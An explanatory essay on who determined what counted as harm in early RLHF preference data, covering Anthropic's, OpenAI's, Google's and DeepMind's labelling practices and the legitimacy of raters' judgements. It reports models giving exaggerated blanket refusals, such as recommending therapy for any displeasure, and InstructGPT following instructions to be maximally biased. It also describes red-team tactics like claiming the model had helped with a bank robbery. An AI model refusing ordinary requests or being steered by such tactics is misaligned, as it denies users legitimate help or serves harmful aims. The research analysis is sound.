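# Who decided what counts as harm in early RLHF preference data

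## How preference data teaches a model what is harmful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's choices between its answers. A developer shows people two answers to the same message, asks which is better or worse on some measure, and uses many thousands of these choices to train the model to produce the kind of answers people favoured. In 2021 and 2022, AI companies paid contract workers to make these choices so that chatbots would become less harmful. Technical papers call the workers crowdworkers, labelers, annotators or contractors; "rater" here covers them all. A rater who marked one answer as more harmful than another had some influence on what a model would later refuse to say. People dispute how much influence raters had and whether anyone had given them the authority to exercise it.

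### From a choice to a behaviour

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of writing until it can plausibly continue almost any passage. At that stage, it will also reproduce the abusive and dangerous parts of that writing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three further steps. The developer trains the model to respond to requests, then collects human preferences and fits a "reward model" to them, and finally adjusts the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model.

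Comparisons are appealing because people can often tell which of two answers is worse without being able to say why. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) expected human feedback to be most useful where intuitions are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". A developer can therefore train a model to avoid harm without ever writing down what harm is. This is convenient for engineering, but it also makes it hard to determine afterwards who decided what counted as harm.

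Suppose a user asks how to open a neighbour's front door without a key. Answer A declines and suggests ringing the neighbour or a locksmith. Answer B gives directions for picking the lock. A rater marks B as more harmful, and the developer stores the pair with A as the preferred answer. Harmlessness data is a collection of such pairs.

The reward model turns these pairs into numbers. It is usually a language model that developers have altered to output a single score, r, for any answer to any message. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

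$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The formula is much older than chatbots. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had the underlying result before the statisticians Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. The formula is closely related to the Elo rating used in chess, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Bai and colleagues equate one point of reward score with about 174 Elo points.

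Suppose that early in training the reward model scores the refusal (A) 0.2 and the lock-picking directions (B) 0.7. The gap r(A) − r(B) is −0.5, so the formula predicts that a rater will prefer A 38% of the time. The rater did prefer A. The reward model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice, here −ln(0.38), or about 0.97. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to raise A's score and lower B's. After many comparisons, the scores might be 1.2 and −0.3. The gap is now 1.5, the predicted probability is 82%, and the penalty is about 0.20. Adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction, because the formula uses only the gap between scores.

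Once trained, the reward model can score answers that no rater has seen, so a small group of people can affect a very large number of conversations. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this stage, Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from the collected dialogues and another 369,000 written by a language model. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score as the model drifts from its starting point, because a model trained hard to score well produces answers that the reward model rates highly but a person would not like. Anthropic set that penalty very low, at 0.001 times a standard measure of drift (the Kullback-Leibler divergence).

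If seven of ten raters prefer the refusal in the lock-picking pair, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. This gap reproduces the 70% split exactly, and it is narrower than it would be if fewer raters had dissented. Reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards the higher-scoring answer. If these were the only two answers available and the model started out equally likely to give either, at the mathematical optimum it would refuse 70% of the time with a penalty weight of 1, and almost always with a weight of 0.001. Real training stops well short of that optimum but moves in the same direction, so the model can end up refusing nearly every time even though three in ten raters preferred the other answer.

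When there are more than two answers, scoring them by reward works like a voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* shows that if choices fit the Bradley-Terry pattern, ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score, which is the average probability that an answer beats a randomly drawn alternative. This rule follows from the Bradley-Terry formula, so nobody at a laboratory had to choose it.

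RLHF has since become, in Lambert's account, one piece of a longer sequence of training that developers call post-training.

### Whose hands a label passes through

At least five parties can change what a harm label ends up recording.

Whoever writes the prompts determines which situations the data cover. If nobody asks about locks, the data contain no judgement about locks. Anthropic's raters wrote their own prompts, while most of the prompts for OpenAI's InstructGPT came from customers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, notes that those customers were selected from a waitlist whose first members were OpenAI employees.

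Raters choose which answer is better or safer. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls their latitude in making this judgment "alignment discretion" and argues that it has gone largely unexamined. Some discretion is unavoidable because principles conflict and don't cover every case.

Whoever writes the labelling instructions can narrow that discretion. Labellers told to assume that users mean well would see the lock-picking answer as help for someone who needs to get in to feed a neighbour's cat, while labellers told to imagine the worst plausible user would see it as help for a burglar.

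Developers often use a vendor, such as Scale AI, Upwork or Amazon Mechanical Turk, to recruit and pay raters. Vendors can matter more than the technical papers suggest. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at two image-labelling companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and interviewed 24 annotators, managers and engineers. They found that clients' demands and the company hierarchy shaped how annotators read the images, and that people at the companies often presented the resulting categories as a technical matter. The study is evidence only by analogy, because it concerned images and the researchers deliberately chose firms with clear hierarchies over crowdwork platforms, which made pressure from above more likely to be visible. Still, it suggests that it is unsafe to assume a label expresses the annotator's private opinion.

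Finally, a researcher selects the raters, decides whom to drop, and chooses how to combine the results. Bai and colleagues let raters indicate how strongly they preferred an answer, but discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight, so a rater who found one answer slightly worse and a rater who found it appalling could contribute identical data.

### Deciding, and having the right to decide

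"Who decided what counts as harm?" can be a question about causes or about entitlement. To answer the causal question, researchers look at hiring records, instructions and agreement rates to find out who would have changed the labels by acting differently. The question about entitlement is who, if anyone, had the right to decide for people who might disagree.

Political philosophers have long made a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* separates political power, the ability to get others to act as one wishes, from de facto authority, which people generally obey, and legitimate authority, which has a moral right to rule. Thomas Hobbes thought that any ruler who could keep order deserved obedience, which made the last two the same, but most later writers disagree. With harm labels too, a researcher might have controlled every label without any right to,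 or a representative panel might have had an excellent claim to decide but no influence.

Developers seem entitled to set the tone of their models without anyone's permission, as a newspaper sets its house style. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, accepts that they have property rights and reputational interests in how their models talk. This argument is less convincing when a model used by a large public treats a contested political or moral question as settled. Coyne would have developers seek binding input from the community on politically controversial questions, and *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) identifies the unauthorised use of public-facing authority by private actors as one point where legitimacy falters.

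### Three roles for a rater

Coyne, of the University of Toronto, argues that papers on RLHF seldom make clear what raters are for, and distinguishes three possible roles.

When raters act as an extension of the developer, they apply the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to consider. They should answer as they think the developer would, and the developer has no reason to keep a label it disagrees with.

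When raters serve as evidence, they tell the developer something it does not already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is dangerous, or a community's opinion, such as whether a phrase is offensive. The developer still decides what counts as harm, though it would be irrational to ignore good evidence.

When raters act as an authority, their choice gives the developer a reason to follow it even if the developer believes it is mistaken, much as a vote binds people who voted the other way. The reason comes from who the raters are and holds even if they are wrong. Coyne thinks it implausible that a lone rater could have this authority. A group might have it if its members are a random or representative selection of the public and the developer has agreed, at least implicitly, to be bound by their choice.

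Each role calls for a different way of collecting data, as Coyne sets out:

| Role | Selecting raters | Wording the task | Checking labels | Combining labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the developer would; drop those who diverge too much | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare with the developer's own answers, or raters with one another | A single verdict usually suffices; disagreement is noise |
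| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Ask whether the answer is harmful, given what the rater knows | Look for agreement among raters | A single verdict usually suffices |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who read the community well | Ask whether most people would find the answer offensive | Avoid both agreement scores and the developer's answers | Keep the proportion on each side |
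| Authority | A random, representative group | Ask whether the system should be able to produce the answer | Avoid both agreement scores and the developer's answers | A question of fairness; majority rule is a starting point |

The column on checking labels is the most useful for reading old papers. A developer that tests raters against its own answers is using them to apply its own judgment, regardless of what it may have written about human values. Low agreement among raters is a defect if they are all trying to find one correct answer, but it is roughly what one should expect if they are meant to represent a divided public.

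Some roles cannot be combined. A developer cannot pick raters because they agree with it and then claim that their verdict carries independent authority. Evidence and authority are more compatible. Coyne borrows the philosopher David Estlund's example of a jury, whose verdict can be binding both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are chosen at random. Extension and evidence usually conflict, unless the developer's own aim is to track the facts or the community's standards.

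Vague instructions can also cause problems. "Evaluate whether this output is offensive" could apply to any of these roles, so one rater may guess at company policy, another may use their own moral judgment, and a third may try to imagine what people in their community would think. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why raters so often disagree. This is plausible, but he offers no experiment to support it and calls for research on how instructions affect raters.

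An obvious objection to the authority role is that the developer hires the raters, writes the question and can end the project. Coyne replies that governments also set up independent agencies and then keep their distance. The comparison is fair up to a point, but it means that a developer delegates authority to its raters only if it does not keep correcting them.

### Six tests of legitimacy

Coyne's roles describe what raters might be doing. Judging whether anyone, rater or developer, had a right to decide takes further criteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) surveys theories that ground the right to rule in consent, participation, superior knowledge or publicly acceptable reasons. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* adds the chance to contest decisions and obtain a remedy, and *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) breaks accountability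 down into transparency, answerability and the possibility of sanctions. Between them these works supply six tests:

- Authorisation: the people subject to the decision, or someone entitled to act for them, gave the decision-maker the job.
- Representation: those who decide are a fair sample of the people whom the decision affects, or speak for them.
- Competence: the decision-maker is likelier than the available alternatives to judge well.
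- Publicity: people whom the decision affects can find out what the standard is and the reasons for it.
- Openness to challenge: someone who thinks a decision wrong can take it to an impartial reviewer with the power to change it.
- Accountability: an outside body can obtain information about the decision, demand a justification and impose consequences.

Philosophers disagree about which of these tests are essential. John Simmons argues that only actual consent makes a state legitimate, so authorisation matters far more than the other tests. Joseph Raz holds that authority is justified when people who follow it act better on the reasons they already have, which favours competence. Many democratic theorists would accept neither view without equal participation. The tests also conflict in practice. Screening raters for skill at spotting harm may improve competence but make the group less like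 the public, while a randomly drawn panel would resemble the public more but may be less skilled.

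## The view that raters' own sense of harm should decide

On this view, raters should have the final word on what counts as harm, because people can recognise a cruel or reckless reply without a definition, and a definition written by a company would mostly add the company's opinions to theirs. Anthropic's 2022 project is a good test of this view. Bai and colleagues wrote that their goal was "not to define or prescribe" what "helpful" and "harmless" mean, and that for the most part they let raters interpret the words as they saw fit. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the harm half of the project in more detail. It also leaves "harmful" undefined, calling it "a complex and subjective concept".

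### What a rater did

Anthropic collected its harmlessness data through red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model say or do something harmful. A rater wrote a short description of their planned attack and then started a conversation with the model. After each message, the rater saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one. The conversation continued from that answer, usually for up to four exchanges. At the end, the rater scored from 0 to 4 how successfully they had made the assistant say something bad. Each task consisted of five such conversations.

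Ganguli and colleagues showed raters two answers at a time for two reasons. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so two answers gave the rater twice as many chances to find a harmful one. Each choice also produced a labelled pair for training a reward model.

Before training, the researchers reversed the label. In the lock-picking example, a rater who is trying to get burglary advice picks the directions as the more harmful answer, and the reward model learns to score the refusal higher. But the conversation continues from the directions. The rater might next ask how to keep the neighbour's dog quiet, and the model writes both new answers as if it had already explained how to pick the lock.

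This design let raters push the model as far as it would go, which suited Anthropic's research on harmful behaviour, but it limited what the model could learn from their judgement. Bai and colleagues found that at an earlier stage of the project many of their trained models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. They attributed this to the data, in which raters had shown the model what not to do but, beyond the opening exchange, had almost never shown it a good reply to a bad request. The researchers wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, but "I can't answer that" was much easier to learn and already scored well.

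Early in the project, Anthropic had tried asking raters for the least harmful answer instead. Raters sometimes found it confusing to provoke the model while rewarding its good behaviour, and they often made mistakes. So although the researchers left the meaning of harm open, they decided which question about harm the raters would answer, and that choice visibly affected the model.

### Short instructions for harm, long ones for help

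Anthropic gave raters red-team instructions that fit in a pop-up window. It asked them to make the assistant behave badly and say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". Raters also got a brief list of example topics, a warning about upsetting content, and advice to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per attack. The instructions gave no guidance on whether an insult is worse than a dangerous recipe, or whether an answer that would fail in practice is less harmful than one that would work.

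Anthropic's researchers did give raters a view about harm, but they put it in the instructions for the helpfulness task. A page linked from those instructions said that the assistant should never condone obviously bad or illegal behaviour, and should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. On the same page, the researchers described a good answer as a thoughtful, honest and reasonable attempt to help, of the kind a friend or an expert might give. They warned raters to be suspicious of statistics and web links, because the model often invented them. In an example about introducing a new dog to a cat, they explained what was wrong with each bad answer: an irrelevant request to describe the pets, a made-up website, and a false claim by the assistant to own animals.

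Anthropic's researchers kept in daily contact over Slack with a group of about 30 "select" workers and discussed difficult cases with them. At an intermediate stage, the researchers gave this group more guidance, in a message with suggestions for both tasks. Most of the advice on harmlessness concerned tactics, such as pretending that the model had helped with a bank robbery the day before, or asking why it is important to put machine screws in pasta. But one suggestion asked raters to request important information and "view factual inaccuracy as harmful", which gave raters who had thought of harm as abuse or danger a reason to count factual mistakes as well.

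Coyne treats the Slack channel as a small inconsistency in a project that otherwise relied on raters' independent judgement, because researchers were diluting that judgement with their own. He allows that this may have been necessary in practice. The message probably did not reach every rater, because it went to the select workers, and Anthropic also gave red-team tasks to a second, looser group recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

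The amount of data also bears on how much the raters' sense of harm could count. Bai and colleagues gathered comparisons in three phases, each with different models writing the answers:

| Phase | Models writing the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A language model already steered towards helpful, honest and harmless conversation | 44,000 | 42,000 |
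| Rejection sampling | The same kind of model, showing only the candidates that an early reward model scored highest | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Models trained with RLHF and updated about once a week | 22,000 | None |

Nearly all the harm judgements therefore concern the first and weakest models. Raters continued to correct later models on helpfulness for weeks, but in this dataset they had almost no chance to do the same for harm. Their options were also limited because researchers had steered the base model with fourteen sample conversations, so the answers already leaned towards Anthropic's idea of good behaviour.

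### Choosing raters by their writing

Anthropic's researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges of its answers. They read samples of the most prolific workers' dialogues, looked for sophistication and variety, and kept a list of those they wanted to keep working with. They did not select raters by checking their labels against Anthropic's own. They vetted workers from the freelancing site Upwork in a similarly light way. They banned a few people for very poor work but did not drop anyone for disagreeing with Anthropic about harm.

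The researchers let raters' own sense of harm decide partly on principle and partly for convenience. They tried having raters review one another's conversations, but found that agreement between the reviewer and the original rater was a poor guide to quality. Raters who took on difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores because the choice between answers was harder, so filtering on agreement would have penalised the people whose judgement the project most needed.

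For anyone who wants raters to decide, the project's most attractive feature is that a rater could think Anthropic's researchers prudish or careless, label accordingly and keep the job. The weak point is the guess that good writers are good judges of harm, which Bai and colleagues did not test directly. Someone can write an inventive attack on the model without knowing whether the chemistry in its reply is correct. Selecting for polished prose may also favour people of a certain education, whose sense of what is offensive may differ from other people's.

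### The case for leaving harm undefined

Anthropic's researchers gave practical reasons for their approach. They wanted to draw on intuitions that are hard to formalise, so they chose conversation, a task that feels natural and familiar. They also hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as good value for money as a smaller, more thoroughly checked dataset.

The attacks that raters wrote give some support to the argument about diversity. Ganguli and colleagues later asked reviewers to sort a sample of 1,000 attacks using a list of 20 topics, which the researchers had drawn from published taxonomies, industry moderation guidelines and their own reading of the worst conversations. Reviewers often had to use the label "Other". A developer that began with a fixed list of harms would presumably have missed some of these cases. But open instructions can also miss harms. The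 models had been trained partly on computer code, yet no rater asked for a malicious program. The researchers had considered mentioning such attacks but decided against it for fear of limiting raters' creativity, and they admitted that they did not know how to balance guidance against creativity.

The reward model trained on these labels also gave clearly lower scores to replies that other people had marked as harmful, when Bai and colleagues tested it on chatbot conversations from an earlier public dataset. On comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that Anthropic had published before, it chose the better answer 86% of the time, against a mean human score of 75% reported by another research group. The researchers concluded that the raters had taught the model "the desired lessons". These results are good evidence that ordinary judgement, with little instruction, can train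 a usable model, but weaker evidence for letting raters decide, because Anthropic's own researchers had settled which answers in the comparisons were better.

There is also a political argument for this view. Whoever writes the definition of harm for a widely used assistant gains influence over what many people can read and ask. If many raters each follow their own conscience instead, no single doctrine governs the result, and no executive can change it by rewriting the definition. Bai and colleagues shared some of this worry, complaining that private companies make decisions about this kind of data opaquely, under governance structures that give power to people with a financial interest.

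I would not dismiss this argument, but leaving the judgement to many raters keeps out a company's doctrine only if the company does not bring it back through the questions, the guidance or the choice of answers to compare. It also does not keep out assumptions that the raters share. When the researchers asked a trained model whether two men should be allowed to marry, it described the state of United States law and the views of Americans. They thought this was probably because US-based raters had trained it in English. Nobody had written a rule that American law was the relevant standard, so a reader in another country had no rule to find and object to.

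The political argument also depends on there being a real crowd, and a small number of prolific raters supplied most of the data.

### Would a crowd get it right?

Condorcet's jury theorem, which the French mathematician and philosopher published in 1785, is a precise version of the "wisdom of the crowd". It applies when a group chooses between two options, one of which is correct, and each member votes independently with the same probability, greater than one half, of being right. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and this probability approaches certainty.

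Take three raters who are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, and there are three ways to pick the one who is wrong:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

If raters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority vote of three raters is right 78.4% of the time. With five raters this rises to 83.7%, and with eleven to 92.2%. But when raters are wrong more often than right, the majority is less accurate than a single rater. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time.

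Some harm labels meet the jury theorem's conditions better than others. The theorem requires a correct answer that does not depend on the vote, which Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call its main metaphysical assumption. There is such an answer to whether a set of instructions would produce a working bomb, but there may not be one to whether a joke about a religion is more harmful than a joke about a disability. If there isn't, a larger crowd gives a better estimate of what people think, but not of which joke is more harmful.

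When a question has a correct answer, raters must also be able to identify it. Ganguli and colleagues worried that some raters asked how to make bombs or methamphetamine without knowing enough to evaluate the reply. These raters may well pick the more fluent answer over the more dangerous one, and adding more raters who lack the same knowledge would reinforce the mistake.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that shared evidence, concepts and circumstances push people's votes in the same direction. Raters who never speak to each other can therefore still make the same mistakes. Anthropic's raters lived in one country and worked from the same instructions, and some read the same Slack messages.

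Suppose instead that each rater is right 80% of the time on four comparisons in five, but only 30% of the time on the fifth because something misleads everybody, perhaps a polite tone that hides dangerous advice. The average is still 70%, but a majority of three is now right 76% of the time, and even an enormous crowd can't do better than 80%, because it gets every misleading case wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a theorem with this more modest conclusion, that large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups". A defender of the raters should claim, at most, something like this.

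### One label for each comparison

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that many people vote on the same question, but each of Anthropic's labels came from one person. The rater who held a conversation chose between the two answers in it, and that choice became the label. If raters were right 70% of the time, 70% of the labels were right, because there was no majority vote to raise the accuracy.

Any pooling of raters' judgments had to happen inside the reward model. Suppose 1,000 raters each judge one pair of responses, lock-picking directions and a refusal, and 700 pick the directions as more harmful. If the reward model treats all these pairs as alike, it fits a single gap of about 0.85 points in favour of the refusal, and so ranks the refusal higher in all 1,000 pairs, including the 300 where the rater chose otherwise. This corrects the 300 choices if they were slips, much as a majority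 vote would have, but if those raters thought that people who lock themselves out deserve help, it overrides a minority view without anyone having consulted that minority as a group.

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, explain how RLHF differs from an election. Voters usually judge a fixed list of candidates. In RLHF, each rater sees a few of the possible answers, few raters see any given answer, and the reward model must score answers that nobody has seen. Dai and Fleisig distinguish extending a set of preferences to new answers from combining the preferences of people who disagree, and argue that RLHF research has concentrated almost entirely on the first. That focus is reasonable only if raters do not disagree in ways that matter.

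In Anthropic's case the raters also chose their own topics, so different people judged harm on different subjects, and a subject that interested only one rater was judged by that rater alone. Ganguli and colleagues noticed that some people reused a template, asking for an insulting term that started with a given letter for one group after another. Mechanical Turk workers earned money per task, which rewarded working quickly in this way. A hundred comparisons made from such a template add a hundred labels to the training data, but they all reflect one person's opinion about insults.

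One result suggests that pooling the raters' judgments did some good. On about 320 comparisons, Bai and colleagues found that their largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the raters did, as one would expect if the model had averaged out some of the raters' individual mistakes. However, the sample mixed helpfulness with harm, and the researchers suspected that it was unrepresentative. The result also measures agreement with the researchers, which is an odd standard if the raters' opinions should prevail.

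### What the researchers claimed

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described their work as a test of whether certain techniques could make a model more helpful and harmless, and said that raters' common sense was sufficient for that purpose. They did not argue that raters had the right to decide what counts as harm, and they avoided the deeper question of how an AI model in public use ought to behave. This makes it difficult to read the project as giving raters that authority. On Coyne's account, a developer must at least implicitly agree to be bound by its raters, and researchers who use people's intuitions to test a method have not agreed to this.

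They also thought that researchers alone should not answer the question they had set aside. They suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could build a high-quality set of comparisons for training and testing models. Its governance would give a wider range of people a say in how it created and curated the data. They called the idea speculative and did not work out who would sit on such a body or how it would settle disagreements. But it would take the decision away from private companies without handing it to whichever contractors were available.

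## The view that raters only carried out the developers' judgement

Anthropic's researchers left raters to define harm, whereas OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers wrote a definition and tested applicants against their own answers. In a section of their paper headed "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that, as well as the raters' preferences, "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and so by proxy to OpenAI's. They wrote the labelling instructions and answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

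On this view, researchers held the authority over what counted as harm throughout, and raters applied a standard they had almost no say in setting. Coyne, who calls raters in this position an extension of the developer, uses InstructGPT as his leading example. If the view is right, the labels should have changed whenever the researchers changed their minds, and replacing one competent rater with another should have made little difference.

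### Choosing raters who agreed

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, and chose them from a larger group of candidates on four criteria:

1. Flagging sensitive text. The researchers labelled a set of prompts and answers for anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent or political content, and measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
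2. Ranking answers. Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared the rankings with their own.
3. Writing answers to sensitive prompts. The researchers picked prompts that called for a nuanced reply and scored each candidate's attempts from 1 to 7.
4. Self-assessment. Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

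The researchers set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the first two tests and 6 out of 7 on the third, and made the final choice subjectively. Three of the four criteria therefore favour candidates who judge as the researchers would. The fourth asked candidates what they knew, because OpenAI wanted a team that could recognise insults against many groups but for legal reasons could not hire by demographic criteria. Coyne sees a minor inconsistency, because a developer that only wants its own judgement copied does not need outside knowledge. But a developer may well want to avoid slurs that it would not recognise, and it can hire people who know them while still deciding the policy itself.

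The cutoffs were less strict than they look. In OpenAI's earlier summarisation project, researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a candidate who reached 75% on the ranking test may have matched the researchers about as closely as they matched each other. The flagging score is harder to interpret because it depends on the mix of items. If a quarter of the items were sensitive, a candidate who flagged nothing would score 75%.

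OpenAI hired a second group of raters from the same vendors without screening them. They produced no training data, but they preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of its predecessor, GPT-3, about as often as the screened raters did. This suggests that the screening did not lead the model to produce answers that only screened raters would prefer. It is weak evidence about harm, though, because only about 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model had sensitive content. Most comparisons concerned ordinary tasks such as drafting a story or listing baby names.

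### What OpenAI told its raters

InstructGPT raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking four answers gives the reward model six pairs to learn from, and ranking nine gives it 36. Raters also wrote sample answers, which the model learned to imitate before any reinforcement learning.

For the final evaluation of the model, the researchers defined a harmless answer as one that does not cause physical, psychological or social harm to people, damage property or the environment, or harm institutions and resources necessary to human wellbeing. Their examples included treating people with kindness, avoiding abusive or threatening language, and not giving bad real-world advice or promoting illegal activity. They also ruled out sexual or violent content "if it's not asked for", which settled a moral question in favour of the user's request.

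Earlier in the project, the researchers had asked raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful". They dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. A toxic passage could harm the user of a chatbot, they noted, but help an engineer who is training a program to detect toxicity. Raters instead ticked boxes for more specific features, such as violent content, denigration of a protected class, or anything inappropriate for a customer assistant. This supports the view that the researchers were in charge, because they chose the narrower questions that replaced the general one about harm.

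Raters also had a longer instruction sheet, which González Barman, Lohse and de Regt examine in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* They argue that raters "do not act in a vacuum", and point out that the developers decided which groups counted as protected. The list includes race, religion, veteran status and genetic information, and closely resembles American anti-discrimination law, although many of the raters lived in Southeast Asia. The sheet also graded examples of harm, listing a sentence about how people usually make home-made bombs as highly harmful and one claiming that Stalin had good reason to think his enemies were plotting against him as potentially harmful. Without guidance, a rater might have called the claim about Stalin false or merely debatable.

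No instruction sheet covers every case, and researchers filled some of the gaps by answering raters' questions in the chat room. An answer about one difficult case could settle similar cases later. OpenAI kept the team small so that researchers could communicate closely with people who did the work full-time. The researchers also revised the instructions as they gave feedback and worked out what they wanted to measure.

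Ouyang and colleagues thought one habit of InstructGPT, hedging, came from their instruction that raters reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict it and listed several possible outcomes. The researchers suspected that raters had followed the instruction by rewarding hedged answers, and that the reward model had learned to do the same. They did not test this explanation by collecting labels without the instruction.

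### Helpfulness first, then harmlessness first

The clearest sign of the researchers' control is that they reversed the raters' priorities. They told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about".

Suppose an InstructGPT rater had compared the two lock-picking answers. The rater should have chosen the directions under the training priority, because they do what the user asked, but would usually have chosen the refusal under the evaluation priority. The same rater could therefore have produced opposite labels without changing their opinion about burglary.

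The model behaved as one would expect from the training priority. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps its greatest limitation is that it usually follows instructions even when doing so could cause harm in the real world. When they told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Nobody had the same answers labelled under both priorities, so this was not a controlled experiment, and the researchers asked for more study of how instructions affect labels. Still, it is hard to see how the raters' private views could explain the result better than their instructions do.

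The reversal also complicates the idea that raters copied the researchers' values. The researchers cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, yet the training labels ranked both below helpfulness. They chose this order because teaching a model to refuse would have required design decisions they wanted to leave for later. Acceptable risk varies between applications, and a model that learns to refuse may start refusing innocent requests. The training labels therefore followed a research plan rather than the researchers' opinion of what makes a good answer.

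### Rules at Google and DeepMind

Google wrote a much longer standard for LaMDA, a family of chatbot models. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) describe in *LaMDA* how their team developed 22 safety objectives in line with the company's AI Principles. The objectives fall into three groups: risks of harm, unjust impacts on people, and misinformation or opinions likely to provoke strong disagreement.

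Some items describe what almost anyone would call harm, such as instructions for human trafficking. Others look more like a large company's caution. LaMDA was not supposed to give financial advice on investments or taxes, take a position that someone could interpret as for or against a political party, or make health and safety claims, including claims about how dangerous an activity is. Read literally, the last item covers a warning that the ice on a pond is too thin for skating, so a rater who thought the warning useful would still have to mark it as a violation.

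Google collected about 8,000 conversations with LaMDA, some natural, some on sensitive topics and some in which people tried to provoke unsafe replies. Three other raters then judged each reply, answering "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether it violated each safety objective. A reply counted as safe if at least two of them answered "no" on every objective. Google trained LaMDA to predict these labels and to discard candidate replies that scored too low on safety, but did not use the labels for reinforcement learning.

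Even with three raters, the researchers' formula affected the outcome. Suppose one rater thinks a reply gives dangerous advice, a second thinks it is biased, and the third sees nothing wrong. Two of the three consider the reply unsafe, but it counts as safe because at least two raters found no violation on each separate objective.

Google also prepared a way to check raters against experts. Ten people tried out versions of the task, and four specialists in fairness, user experience and machine learning judged 100 conversations, citing the relevant objective each time, to create a reference set for quality control. Thoppilan and colleagues say they compared raters with experts only to a limited extent because subjective judgements are difficult to capture, so Google's check was probably looser than OpenAI's hiring test.

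*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) introduces Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that can search the web for evidence, and splits the standard into 23 short rules for it to follow. Twelve of the rules concern harm, and the rest concern correctness and helpfulness. The researchers based the harm rules on published work about harmful language, and an in-house legal expert helped word the rules on medical, legal and financial advice.

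Several of Sparrow's harm rules are plain, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening." But the harm category also includes four rules against posing as a person. Sparrow must not build a relationship with the user, pretend to have a body or a life history, or claim to have feelings or opinions. A rater looking for harmful replies might not include one that only states a preference, such as "I prefer tea."

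A Sparrow rater saw one rule, tried to make the model break it, and rated on a five-point scale whether it had. Because each rule had to make sense on its own, a rater did not need to know the whole policy or how DeepMind would weigh one rule against another. Glaese and colleagues count it as an advantage that they could change the weighting after collecting the labels. A developer can therefore decide later, without consulting any rater, that the rule on financial advice matters more than the rule on insults.

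DeepMind trained its raters by having them first complete five to ten practice tasks that the researchers had written. After each task, raters saw the correct answer and an explanation of the expert's choice. For judging rule violations, the researchers also wrote comprehension checks with answers they considered clear, and kept data only from raters who passed at least 75% of them.

Coyne classifies Sparrow's raters as suppliers of evidence because whether a reply offers financial advice seems to be a matter of fact. Their training suggests that they also extended the researchers' judgement. The raters reported what the model had said, but the researchers had decided what to look for and had checked the raters' answers against their own, which Coyne elsewhere treats as a sign of extension.

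| Project | Who defined harm | How fully | How the developer selected raters | Labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH (Anthropic) | Raters, within a task the researchers designed | No definition; a short list of example topics | US-based Mechanical Turk workers and Upwork freelancers, mainly judged on their writing | One |
| InstructGPT (OpenAI) | Researchers | A general definition with examples and guidance on trade-offs | Screening for agreement with researchers, sensitive writing and self-assessed knowledge | One for most comparisons |
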